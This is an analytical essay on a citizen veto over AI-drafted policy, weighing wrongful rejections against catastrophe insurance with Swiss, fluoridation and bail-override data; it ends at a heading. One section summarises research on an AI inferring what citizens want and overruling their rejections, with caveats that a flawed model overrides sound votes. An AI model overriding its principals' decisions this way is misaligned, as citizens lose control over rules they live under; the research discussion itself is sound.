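# A citizen veto on AI policy proposals: wrongly rejected good policy against insurance for rare catastrophes

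## What a citizen veto does and the two errors it makes

Under a citizen veto on AI policy proposals, an AI system drafts policy and citizens vote to accept or reject each draft. An accepted draft takes effect, and a rejection leaves the status quo in place. Citizens cannot amend a draft or write their own. No government appears to run such a system yet, but AI already helps to write laws and regulations in several places. Popular votes that can only block a law have existed since the nineteenth century.

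Citizens who hold a veto will sometimes block proposals that would have left them better off, and will sometimes let through proposals that leave them worse off. Removing the veto would end the wrongful blocking, but every bad proposal would then be adopted. The case for the veto weakens as proposals improve. But a rare proposal could do so much damage that blocking it once would outweigh the loss of many good ones.

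### AI drafting and popular vetoes in 2026

AI already helps draft policy in the United States. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with its own version of Gemini, Google's AI model. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, and one employee understood the staff's future job to be proofreading. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, still unpublished at the time. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, seemed to care more about volume than quality ("We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes). *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the Treasury Department has a tool that picks out regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool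 to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) describes how a group of conservative House Republicans used a purpose-built AI tool to help prepare a proposal for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts.

The drafts vary in quality. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report on the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into statutory text. A person who has advised the office said that its lawyers spend longer repairing AI-written bills than they would spend writing them from scratch. This is only one person's account. Unlike these lawyers, citizens with a veto can't repair a bad draft and can only reject it, which matters for everything below.

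The United Arab Emirates has announced more ambitious plans. In September 2026 its Cabinet approved an AI adviser made up of 32 specialised assistants, which analyse policies and legislation and make recommendations to ministers (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*). In November the minister Mariam Al Hammadi described another system, which is meant to find gaps in the law and propose drafts for specialists to review. The government expects it to shorten the legislative cycle by up to 70% and hopes to make it available next year, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026, *مريم الحمادي*). Public opinion will be one of its inputs. Neither report mentions a popular vote.

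The American public has a weak say on proposed regulations. Agencies collect comments before they finalise a rule, and several now use or test AI to manage those comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. A commenter can object and hope that a court later agrees, but cannot vote to stop the rule.

Swiss voters can. Switzerland wrote the referendum into its constitution in 1874 as a control on parliament's laws, as the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The way to modern direct democracy in Switzerland* recounts. The version closest to a citizen veto is the optional referendum. Under Article 141 of the constitution, quoted in International IDEA's *Legal provisions for optional referendums at national level*, any 50,000 voters or any eight cantons can force a national vote on a new federal act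 if they ask within 100 days of its official publication. Parliament writes the text and the voters say yes or no. (Swiss citizens can also draft constitutional amendments through the popular initiative, a power that the citizen veto leaves out.)

Swiss voters rarely have to use the optional referendum. Swissinfo reports that around 6% of parliamentary decisions have gone to a popular vote since it was introduced. The Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Politics* (2024) counts 209 optional referendums up to March 2024, and voters accepted the law in 58% of them. Voters have therefore blocked about 42% of the laws that somebody challenged, and roughly one in forty of all parliament's decisions. The timing of the vote probably raises the number of rejections. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, observed in 2005 that voters oppose a law more willingly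 before it comes into force than after they have seen it applied. Citizens judging AI proposals would always vote before seeing them applied.

The closest anyone seems to have come to combining AI policy proposals with a citizen veto is a hypothetical scenario. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system drafts a citizens' initiative for mass deportations, runs the signature drive and fills the campaign with invented personas, and 58% of voters approve. That system is financed by opaque networks and pushes a single measure, so it differs from an AI that routinely proposes policy. But a citizen veto would share the risk that one system could both write a law and shape what voters believe about it.

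Californians may soon vote on the opposite idea, a constitutional amendment that would invalidate any law in whose making AI had replaced human decisions. Maggy Krell, a member of the State Assembly, planned to introduce it on 7 December 2026, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write the state's laws* (2026). Krell did not explain how anyone would establish that AI had replaced human decisions. A law that an AI drafted and a majority of citizens approved would be hard to classify, since humans would make the final decision but AI would do nearly all the work before it. The amendment needs two-thirds of both chambers and then the approval of the voters, who would be accepting or rejecting a text that they did not help write. Legislators are often in a similar position, since legal experts told NPR that they often adopt bills from staff, interest groups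 and lobbyists with few changes.

### The four outcomes

From here on, a proposal is good if citizens would judge it better for them than the status quo, given the relevant facts and time to weigh them, and bad otherwise. Some democratic theorists reject that standard. The status quo is whatever would have happened without the proposal, which may include things getting worse, and it counts as zero. Rejecting a sound plan for a failing pension system therefore scores zero even though the pensions keep failing, and the loss from rejecting it is counted as the gain that citizens gave up.

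| | Citizens accept | Citizens reject |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposal | Citizens get the gain | False rejection: citizens forgo the gain |
| Bad proposal | False acceptance: citizens suffer the loss | Citizens avoid the loss |

Citizens can veto a good proposal or accept a bad one, errors that statisticians call type I and type II. Proposal accuracy, q, is the share of the AI's proposals that are good. The false rejection rate, r, is the share of good proposals that citizens veto. The detection rate, d, is the share of bad proposals that they veto, so the false acceptance rate is one minus d. The share of vetoes that are mistakes can differ greatly from r because it also depends on q.

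A few bad proposals may be catastrophic, causing a loss thousands of times larger than the gain from a good proposal, and citizens often cannot undo them. Citizens might spot these more easily than ordinary bad policy, because the stakes are higher and more people look, or less easily, because nothing like them has happened before. Catastrophic proposals therefore have their own detection rate, D.

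Two different things lie behind r and d. One is the threshold, which is how much evidence against a proposal citizens need before they reject it. If they begin to reject on slighter grounds, they catch more bad proposals and block more good ones, so both rates rise together. The other is sensitivity, which is how well citizens can tell good proposals from bad ones whatever threshold they use. Only better sensitivity can raise d without raising r. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for what is here the detection rate. The sense used here comes from the psychology of perception.)

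These rates describe the electorate's decision as a whole, and a majority can be much more reliable than its members. If each of 1,001 voters judged a proposal correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would almost never be wrong. So if a large electorate wrongly vetoes one good proposal in five, the voters' errors are probably correlated, perhaps because many of them heard the same false claim. Voters can also share mistakes with the AI that wrote the proposal, which is worse for the veto because they would then miss the same flaws that the AI missed.

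The yes-or-no format causes some false rejections. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) points out that a popular idea can fail at the ballot because its wording is slightly off, and that its backers may then wait years to try again. An AI could redraft the proposal overnight, which would turn many false rejections into short delays. Faster redrafting would also give bad proposals more chances to pass. If citizens reject a bad proposal 70% of the time and each vote is independent, a bad proposal that can return twice after rejection will pass about two times in three.

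### The value of the veto as a sum

The net value of the veto, V, is the average loss it prevents per proposal minus the average gain it forgoes, compared with adopting everything the AI proposes. Let b be the share of proposals that are bad in the ordinary way and e the share that are catastrophic, so that q, b and e add up to one. Let B be the gain from a good proposal, L the loss from an ordinary bad one and C the loss from a catastrophic one. Then:

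V = b·d·L + e·D·C − q·r·B

This is an accounting identity and assumes nothing about how citizens behave. Without a veto, the average proposal brings q·B − b·L − e·C. With one, citizens still get the good proposals they accept and suffer the bad ones they fail to reject, so the average is q·(1 − r)·B − b·(1 − d)·L − e·(1 − D)·C. V is the second expression minus the first. The disagreements are about which numbers to use and whether the sum captures what matters.

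A running example will help to keep the numbers straight. Let a good proposal be worth 1 and let an ordinary bad one cost 2, on the assumption that a bad law takes time to undo. Citizens veto 20% of good proposals (r = 0.2) and 70% of bad ones (d = 0.7), and for the moment there are no catastrophes. These values are illustrative; nobody has measured them. If 60% of proposals are good, then out of every 100:

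- 60 are good, and citizens veto 12 of them, forgoing 12 units of gain
- 40 are bad, and citizens veto 28 of them, avoiding 56 units of loss

The veto is therefore worth 44 units per 100 proposals, or V = +0.44 for each. Adopting every proposal would have left citizens 0.2 units per proposal worse off than the status quo, while with the veto they are 0.24 better off. Of the 40 vetoes, 12 (30%) were mistakes, although r is only 20%.

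V can be positive even when AI proposals, with the veto in place, leave citizens worse off. If only 30% of proposals were good, V would rise to +0.92 because the veto would have many more bad proposals to stop, but citizens would still lose 0.18 per proposal compared with having no AI proposals. The break-even accuracy is the proposal accuracy above which a veto with given error rates does more harm than good.

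The time and money spent on reviewing are subtracted from V. If studying and voting on a proposal took time and money worth a tenth of a good proposal's value, the +0.44 would fall to +0.34. Reviewing could become the larger problem, since an AI can write much faster than people can read. Swiss voters have decided close to ten national questions a year since 1991, according to Le News (2025), while Zerzan expected a draft rule from Gemini within 20 minutes. A petition requirement like the Swiss one avoids most of the reviewing by sending only challenged laws to a vote, but a bad proposal then takes effect unless enough people notice it in time.

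V cannot be determined from voting records alone. In the running example, citizens veto 40% of proposals, close to the Swiss figure for challenged laws. But citizens with no sensitivity, who veto 40% of good and bad proposals alike, would produce the same rate. If 90% of the proposals they judged were good, V would be −0.28. Telling the two cases apart requires independent evidence of which proposals were good, and for most policies that evidence comes late or never.

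### Four views of what should follow

Critics of the veto argue that as AI proposals improve, citizens will have fewer bad ones to stop and more good ones to wrongly reject, so the veto should be abolished once the proposals are accurate enough. Those who defend it as insurance reply that a small chance of stopping one catastrophe can outweigh the loss of many good proposals. A third group would keep the veto but change how easily citizens can reject proposals, for instance by requiring a larger majority to reject routine proposals than dangerous ones. A fourth group thinks accuracy is the wrong test because people are entitled to refuse the rules they live under, even if they judge badly.

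## The case that the veto costs more as AI proposals improve

The calculation below quantifies the critics' argument. It leaves out catastrophic proposals for now and assumes that citizens' error rates stay the same as proposals improve. Both simplifications favour the critics, since a single catastrophe could outweigh everything else in the calculation and error rates may well change as bad proposals become rare.

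### Break-even accuracy

Without catastrophic proposals, every proposal that isn't good is bad in the ordinary way. So b equals 1 − q, and the net value of the veto becomes:

V = (1 − q)·d·L − q·r·B

V falls in a straight line as q rises. It reaches zero when the losses prevented equal the gains forgone, and solving for q at that point gives the break-even accuracy:

q* = d·L / (d·L + r·B)

In the running example, d·L is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and r·B is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so q* is 1.4/1.6, or 0.875. The veto does more good than harm when fewer than 87.5% of proposals are good.

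| Proposal accuracy (q) | Loss prevented per proposal | Gain forgone per proposal | V | Share of vetoes that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.12 | +0.44 | 30% |
| 0.875 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.18 | −0.04 | 72% |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.198 | −0.18 | 97% |

When 99% of the AI's proposals are good, citizens who judge a thousand of them veto 198 good ones to stop 7 bad ones. They still gain an average of 0.79 units per proposal, but they would gain 0.97 without the veto.

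The same condition can be stated as odds. The veto does more good than harm as long as there are fewer than (d/r)·(L/B) good proposals for each bad one, which is 3.5 × 2 = 7 in the example. This limit depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured. If a bad proposal did ten times as much harm as a good one does good, the limit would be 35 to 1, an accuracy of about 97%. If citizens wrongly vetoed only 5% of good proposals, it would be 28 to 1. Even rejecting proposals at random would help below 2 to 1, because the average AI proposal would then do harm. If each vote used up a tenth of a good proposal's value, break-even accuracy would drop from 0.875 to about 0.81.

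The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz reached a similar conclusion about organisations, that scrutiny is undesirable when the projects are extremely good.

### Rising cost and shrinking benefit

As AI proposals improve, the veto loses value mainly because its benefit shrinks, and only a small part of the loss comes from its rising cost. The gross cost, q·r·B, is 0.12 at 60% accuracy and can never exceed 0.2, which is what citizens would forgo if every proposal were good. The benefit, meanwhile, shrinks towards nothing. Between 60% and 99% accuracy, the veto's net value V falls by 0.624, of which 0.546 comes from the shrinking benefit and 0.078 from the rising cost.

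A veto can therefore become nearly useless without doing much harm. If citizens wrongly blocked only 2% of good proposals, the gains forgone could not exceed 0.02 per proposal, and the case for abolishing the veto would rest almost entirely on the time voting takes. The argument from forgone gains is strong only if r is fairly large or good proposals are very valuable.

Better AI might well make good proposals more valuable, which would raise B and with it the ceiling on the gross cost, r·B. If a more capable system finds policies worth 5 units each and everything else in the example stays the same, the ceiling rises from 0.2 to 1, break-even accuracy falls from 0.875 to about 0.58, and V at 60% accuracy falls from +0.44 to −0.04. At that accuracy the veto does net harm even though four proposals in ten are bad. But more ambitious policies can also do more damage when they go wrong. If L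 grows in proportion to B, break-even accuracy stays at 0.875 and only the size of the stakes changes. The critics' argument therefore holds only if the gains from good proposals grow faster than the losses from bad ones, and it isn't obvious that they would.

The veto also does less harm if a wrongly rejected proposal can return. If such a proposal usually passes at a second vote and the delay removes only a quarter of its value, break-even accuracy rises to about 0.97. This assumes, in the veto's favor, that bad proposals don't benefit from the same second chance.

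### False rejections in Swiss referendums

Voting records can't reveal r directly, but they do limit it. Let R be the share of all proposals that citizens reject. R is made up of good proposals wrongly vetoed, q·r, and bad proposals rightly vetoed, (1 − q)·d. Since the second part can't be negative, q·r can't be larger than R, and so:

r ≤ R/q

The good policy lost to the veto is then worth at most R·B, however accurate the proposals are. The records also let us test the veto without knowing r or d. If m is the share of vetoes that are mistakes, V equals R·[(1 − m)·L − m·B], which is positive whenever m is below L/(L + B). If a bad law does twice as much harm as a good law does good, a critic would have to show that more than two-thirds of the vetoes were mistakes.

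Voters rejected about 42% of the Swiss laws that somebody challenged (R). If 90% of those laws were good, the share of good laws rejected (r) could be anything up to 47%, so the record barely constrains it. Across all of parliament's decisions, R is only about 2.5%, so r is at most 5% even if just half of the laws were good. The Swiss can't have lost very much by rejecting laws, mainly because so few laws reach the ballot.

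Constitutional changes are a better comparison for a vote on every proposal, because parliament's amendments must go to the voters whether or not anyone objects. The Swiss Federal Statistical Office counts 226 of these mandatory referendums up to March 2024, of which 75% passed. A year later, Le News reported 242 votes and a 73% pass rate. With R at 25% and q at 90%, r is at most 28%, so the 20% in the running example is possible. An amendment also needs a majority in most cantons, so some of these proposals may have failed even though most voters supported them.

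Whether voters accept a proposal may depend heavily on who writes it. In the same count, Swiss voters accepted only 11% of the 231 popular initiatives, which citizens draft. If voters were similarly suspicious of an AI's proposals, r could be far above 20%, and the Swiss record doesn't rule that out.

Vote counts also leave out the effects that the threat of a referendum has before any vote. A parliament that expects to lose may soften a bill or drop it, and a dropped bill never appears in R. An AI that learned which proposals fail might likewise stop proposing good policies that are unpopular, and citizens would lose the benefits without any rejection being recorded.

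### The fluoridation referendums

American towns spent decades voting on fluoridation, the addition of a small amount of fluoride to public drinking water to reduce tooth decay. Most experts recommended it. The US Public Health Service did so nationally in 1950, and the American Dental Association and the American Medical Association had endorsed it by 1951 (Mazur 2001, *Looking Back at Fluoridation*).

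Voters rejected fluoridation much more often than elected and appointed bodies did. In a literature review for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Chadwick, Lamia and Zaro-Moore report that voters rejected it in 59% of 1,009 referendums between 1950 and 1967 and in 64% of 150 between 1980 and 1988. The pattern then reversed for a few years, and supporters won 19 of 32 referendums. Between 1980 and 1988, elected and appointed bodies adopted fluoridation in about three in four decisions, compared with roughly one in three referendums. In the 2000 election cycle, councils and boards approved it in ten of eleven votes, while the public rejected it in 14 of 23.

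If fluoridation was good for every town that voted on it between 1950 and 1967, then q is 1 and r is 59%, almost three times the value in the running example. With that r and the example's other numbers unchanged, the veto would do more harm than good once accuracy passed about 70%.

The 59% may not apply to other policies. Most places never held a vote (in 1956, referendums had decided the question in only about 6% of communities), so the towns that did were probably the ones where opposition was already strong. The 1,009 votes were also all on a single proposal, and opponents repeated similar claims from town to town, so the votes are closer to one judgement made many times than to 1,009 separate tests of voters.

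For a citizen veto, the reason voters rejected fluoridation matters more than the exact rate of rejection. Opinion polls before a campaign often showed large majorities in favour, but the vote then went heavily against it. Martin (1989), in *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy*, summarises the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky's explanation that voters heard apparent experts contradict each other, couldn't tell who had more authority, and voted no because it looked like the safe course. Voting no to an AI's proposal would look just as safe, so a little credible-sounding doubt would be enough to raise r, even for excellent proposals.

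Crain, Katz and Rosenthal studied over 700 cities and found that those whose institutions gave citizens more influence adopted fluoridation less often. They wrote that "broad popular participation ... spells defeat to fluoridation", and Sapolsky thought the fluoridation experience confirmed "the inappropriateness of direct citizen involvement in policy-making".

Martin objects that nearly all of these studies assumed fluoridation was beneficial and safe, when they needed to show it, and ignored the scientists who disputed the evidence. Mazur, who is less sympathetic to the opponents' later claims, still calls the early promotion reckless. The Public Health Service began a ten-year trial in 1945 and endorsed fluoridation five years later. Its safety data consisted of crude comparisons between communities and examinations of children in one city after three or four years of exposure. Voters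 in 1952 who wanted to wait for more evidence were not unreasonable, even if waiting left them worse off.

Towns that rejected fluoridation probably had more tooth decay as a result. According to Chadwick and colleagues, early studies found 50–70% less decay in the permanent teeth of children in fluoridated communities. Later estimates are lower, at 18–40%, partly because people elsewhere now get fluoride from toothpaste and from food and drink made with fluoridated water. Cochrane's *Water fluoridation less effective now than in past* reports the same decline from a review of 157 studies. So a town that wrongly rejected fluoridation in 1955 gave up more than one that does so today.

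Whether fluoridation counts as good at all is again in dispute, this time over children's intelligence. The National Toxicology Program's *NTP monograph on the state of the science concerning fluoride exposure* (2024) concluded with moderate confidence that exposure above 1.5 milligrams per litre goes with lower IQ in children, and that lower levels need more study. The recent American legal dispute was about 0.7 milligrams per litre, where the evidence is mixed:

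- The *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water* found that two reliable prospective studies linked levels of 0.7 to 1.4 milligrams per litre to lower IQ and two did not. It put the possible effect at 1 to 4 points and warned that other differences between regions might explain it.
- Warren, Rumore and colleagues (2026), in *Municipal water fluoridation, adolescent IQ, and cognition across the life course*, followed 10,317 people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. They found no link between fluoridated water and IQ at 16 or mental performance up to age 80. Only 2 of their 45 main estimates differed from zero, about what chance would produce, though they could not measure how much fluoride each person had consumed.
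- A study of 2,514 American children, which Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) describes, estimated exposure before birth from water records for the mother's address. Higher exposure went with lower scores on fluid cognition, especially in children under seven, according to HealthDay's *Study Raises New Questions About Fluoride Exposure During Pregnancy*.

Utah and Florida have ended fluoridation. In May 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate it, but according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*, the judges did not decide whether fluoride at 0.7 milligrams per litre poses an unreasonable risk.

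The Wisconsin study is the most relevant to the early referendums, since its subjects were children when towns were first voting. Together with the large dental benefits at the time, it suggests that most of the early rejections were mistakes. But if fluoride at 0.7 milligrams per litre turned out to lower IQ by enough to outweigh the dental benefit, the 59% would be a detection rate instead of a false rejection rate. The voters would have been right, although many were worried about cancer or communism. Expert opinion at the time of a vote is therefore an imperfect guide to which rejections were mistakes.

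### People who override better machines

More direct evidence exists on what happens when people can overrule a machine, though most of it concerns individual decisions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people choose between options, and accepting or rejecting a policy is such a task.

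These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI systems in them were much weaker than current ones. The pattern doesn't obviously depend on that weakness. If anything, human involvement would hurt on more tasks with stronger systems, unless people also learn when to defer to them.

Bail decisions are a more realistic case, because professionals make them and the consequences are serious. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who can override a risk-scoring algorithm's recommendations, and compares each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved alone. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make better use of relevant information it lacked and to overreact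 less to striking events. In the terms used here, most judges had almost no sensitivity in the cases where they disagreed with the algorithm, which are the cases a veto affects.

A newer result points the other way. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial in which a judge saw a risk assessment for some defendants and not for others. The assessment did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with either the algorithm or a large language model would have made them less accurate. Overriding a machine does harm only if the machine is better, and that varies from place to place, even for the same type of decision.

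Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) state this condition exactly in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. Their model uses weather and river-flow data to judge whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C on a given day, since water that warm can harm salmon. It is right on 92.7% of test days. Sending some of its predictions to a reviewer raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on those cases. The break-even reviewer accuracy was about 93% by their formula and between 90% and 95% in experiments with simulated reviewers.

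For a citizen veto, that condition applies unchanged only when a bad proposal does exactly as much harm as a good one does good. In the running example, the veto would then break even when the AI's accuracy is 77.8%, and citizens would also judge 77.8% of proposals correctly. If bad proposals do twice as much harm, the veto is worth having until the AI's accuracy reaches 87.5%, where citizens judge only about 79% of proposals correctly. Citizens can therefore be less accurate than the AI and the veto can still be worth having, by a margin that depends on how much worse a bad law is than a missed good one.

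The result also depends on the AI's accuracy on the proposals that citizens challenge, which may be lower than its overall accuracy. Suppose that 95% of all proposals are good, but that citizens challenge one in ten and only 70% of those are good. Voting on every proposal would lose 12 units per 100 proposals, while voting only on the challenged ones would gain about 3. The critics' argument is therefore stronger against a vote on every proposal than against a veto that needs a petition.

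An expert's override only loosely resembles a mass vote. A judge decides alone, whereas a majority can be more reliable than its members as long as they don't share the same mistakes. But judges decide for a living, while only about half of Swiss voters take part in an average vote, and few of them can have studied the text as a judge studies a file. The experiments also had a correct answer to check against, which a vote on policy seldom has. The studies show that a final human check can't be assumed to be harmless, but they don't provide a value for r or d.

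### Inferring what citizens want instead of obeying them

Without a veto, an AI could still treat citizens' votes as evidence about what they want, and decide for itself when a rejection was a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses a simple model of this choice. A human knows what she values but is only "noisily rational", which means that she usually orders better actions but makes random errors, and fewer of them when the stakes are large. A robot shares her goals but doesn't know them in detail, and can learn about them only from her orders.

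In this model, a robot that infers a human's preferences and acts on its best estimate never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys, and it does strictly better if the human makes mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the larger the robot's eventual advantage, although it takes longer to appear because poor orders are also poor evidence of her preferences. The robot gains this advantage by obeying fewer orders as it learns, until in the limit it follows only those that are actually the best choice. Applied to a citizen veto, this would mean an AI that honours the correct rejections and overrules all the others, keeping d while pushing r to zero.

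The result depends on whether the robot's model includes the features the human cares about. Milli and colleagues tested this in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that might matter to the human. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot still did better than the obedient robot, and it obeyed more often than it would have with the true model. When the model left out features the human cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than if it had simply obeyed.

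Fluoridation shows how this could go wrong with a real electorate. Many opponents objected to compulsory medication as well as to supposed health risks. A system that scored proposals only on dental health and cost would count a 59% rejection rate as a very high error rate and would overrule it. Some of those votes would have been sound judgements about something the system left out. The same omission would inflate its estimate of its own accuracy, since it would count as good every proposal that did well on the measures it used. It would then calculate that it was past break-even and that the veto did more harm than good.

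The model also treats human mistakes as random noise, which a robot can average away over many orders. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that citizens share. If a false rumour leads voters to reject every vaccine proposal, an AI that learns from votes may conclude that they dislike vaccines and then repeat their mistake with more confidence.

The paper offers a partial safeguard. The robot begins by obeying for a fixed number of rounds, ten in the simulations, while it checks how often its own inference would have led it to disobey the first order in a sequence. With a good model of the human, this should almost never happen. If it happens often, the robot probably has the wrong features and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this rule recovered much of the loss from missing features and caused no long-run loss when the model was right. A simulated robot can run ten rounds quickly,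 but at the Swiss pace of close to ten national votes a year they would take about a year, and votes on different policies may have too little in common to reveal what is missing. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable.

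## The case that the veto is worth keeping as insurance

Defenders of the veto put catastrophic proposals back into the sum, so that V is again b·d·L + e·D·C − q·r·B. As accuracy approaches 1, the first term goes to zero and the last goes to r·B. The veto then does more good than harm if:

e·D·C > r·B

The left side is the average catastrophic loss that citizens prevent by using the veto, and the right side is the insurance premium, which is the good policy they lose through wrongful vetoes.

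In the running example, the premium is 0.2 units per proposal. Suppose a catastrophe costs 10,000 units. If a good proposal were worth a hundredth of a percent of a year's national income, a catastrophe would cost the whole year's income. If citizens would stop 70% of catastrophic proposals, the veto is worth keeping when at least one proposal in 35,000 is catastrophic. At the Swiss pace of about ten national votes a year, that is one catastrophic proposal every 3,500 years. If citizens would stop only 5%, because they don't recognise a danger nobody has met before, the threshold rises to one proposal in 2,500.

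The table holds accuracy at 99%, where the critics' version of the sum gave −0.18.

| Share of proposals that are catastrophic (e) | Average result per proposal without a veto | V if citizens stop 70% of catastrophes | V if they stop 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.97 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| 1 in 100,000 | +0.87 | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| 1 in 35,000 | +0.68 | +0.02 | −0.17 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.03 | +0.52 | −0.13 |
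| 1 in 2,500 | −3.03 | +2.62 | +0.02 |

The veto's average gain of 0.52 units per proposal comes almost entirely from the chance of stopping one catastrophe. Out of 10,000 proposals, citizens wrongly veto 1,980 good ones, which loses them 1,980 units. They stop 69 ordinary bad ones, which saves 139 units. They also have a 70% chance of stopping the single catastrophic one, which saves 7,000 units on average. A country that voted on only 1,000 such proposals would have a 90% chance of never meeting a catastrophic one, just as most people who insure a house against fire never make a claim, and its voters could reasonably conclude that the veto only got in their way.

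Better accuracy does not refute this argument. If the AI improved from 99% to 99.99% accuracy and one proposal in 10,000 was still catastrophic, V would fall only from +0.52 to +0.50. A lower e would not settle the matter either, because what counts is e·C, the rate of catastrophes multiplied by their size. If the AI made catastrophic mistakes ten times less often but drafted policies with ten times the reach, e·C would stay the same.

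The argument is easy to abuse, since anyone who wants to keep the veto can name a larger C. It is also weak when citizens are poor at detecting catastrophic proposals. At one catastrophe in 2,500, where a 5% detection rate is just enough to justify the veto, citizens would lose about 3 units per proposal by adopting everything, and the veto would hardly reduce that loss. They would do better to switch the drafting system off. With a 70% detection rate, the veto makes the AI's proposals worth having as long as fewer than about one in 3,750 is catastrophic, compared with one in 10,000 if citizens had to adopt everything. If the AI is accurate enough to be worth running without a veto, adding one helps only if citizens reject catastrophic proposals more often than good ones.

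### Losses that citizens cannot undo

So far the sum treats a false rejection as final, but citizens can often adopt a rejected proposal later, while they may never recover from a catastrophic one. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) showed why this asymmetry matters, using the example of wild land that a developer can build on but nobody can restore. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

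Suppose a proposal is equally likely to bring a gain of 10 or a loss of 8, and nobody can reverse it. Adopting it now brings an average gain of 1. If a year's wait would reveal which outcome is coming, citizens could wait and adopt it only in the good case, for an average gain of 5 minus any losses from the delay. Economists call the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision its quasi-option value. If citizens could repeal the law after a year with little loss, waiting would gain them much less, because they could adopt it now and repeal it if it turned out badly.

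The premium is also lower if rejections can be reversed. If a second vote recovers three-quarters of the forgone gain, as in the critics' calculation, the premium falls from 0.2 to 0.05. With a 70% detection rate, one catastrophic proposal in 140,000 would then justify the veto, as long as catastrophic proposals don't also get a second vote.

According to the OECD, the result depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. A veto guarantees none of them. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. That assumption could hold for a policy that another country is already trying, but not for one whose effects appear only in use, because rejecting it delays the learning along with the risk. A small trial would be better, but citizens with a veto must wait for the AI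 to propose one.

The OECD adds that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, for instance when a government invests in equipment that has only one use. The harm from delay can be just as irreversible, as when a flood comes after voters reject a flood barrier but before they approve it in a second vote.

### Risks with fat tails

Nobody has seen a catastrophic proposal from which to estimate e·C. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that evidence can never make such a term safely small, a result he calls the dismal theorem.

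The proof begins with a standard question in economics, how much people would give up today to have a little more in the future. Extra consumption is worth most to people facing ruin, so the answer depends on how likely ruin is. If outcomes follow a bell curve of known width, extreme losses are so improbable that an analyst can ignore them. In practice, people have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the widths that fit the data produces a curve that looks almost the same in the middle but has fatter tails, so extreme outcomes are much more likely. Far out in the tail, the probability of a disaster falls as a power of its size, while the value of relief from it grows exponentially. The value grows faster than the probability falls, so the amount that people should be willing to pay has no upper limit. More data doesn't remove the problem, because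 any finite record mostly describes ordinary outcomes.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor below which civilisation as we know it ends, and a value society places on avoiding that. Nobody knows this value, and it largely determines the result. If it is 1,000 times annual consumption per person, the formula implies that people should give up about 83% of their consumption to escape a 0.5% chance of the end. If it is 100 times, roughly what studies estimate for the value of an individual life, the figure is about 33%.

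So a long record without catastrophes can't justify dropping the e·D·C term for a citizen veto. Weitzman criticises analysts who treat a probability as exactly zero because it is small and imprecise.

The theorem applies only where losses are open-ended. The tail matters much less when a risk affects only a limited part of what a society has. Weitzman worries more about climate change than about asteroids, because astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to estimate the chance of an impact well. A badly drafted change to parking fees cannot end civilisation. The fat-tail argument therefore supports a veto over proposals that could do unlimited damage, but it does not justify wrongly rejecting good policies among the rest.

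Even there, economists disagree about how often it holds. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that the choice of probability distribution matters but finds that the theorem's conditions exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular model. He had already asked whether the principle would freeze all progress if taken too literally, and how to compare the fat tail of climate change with the fat tails of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering.

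### Two errors of unequal gravity

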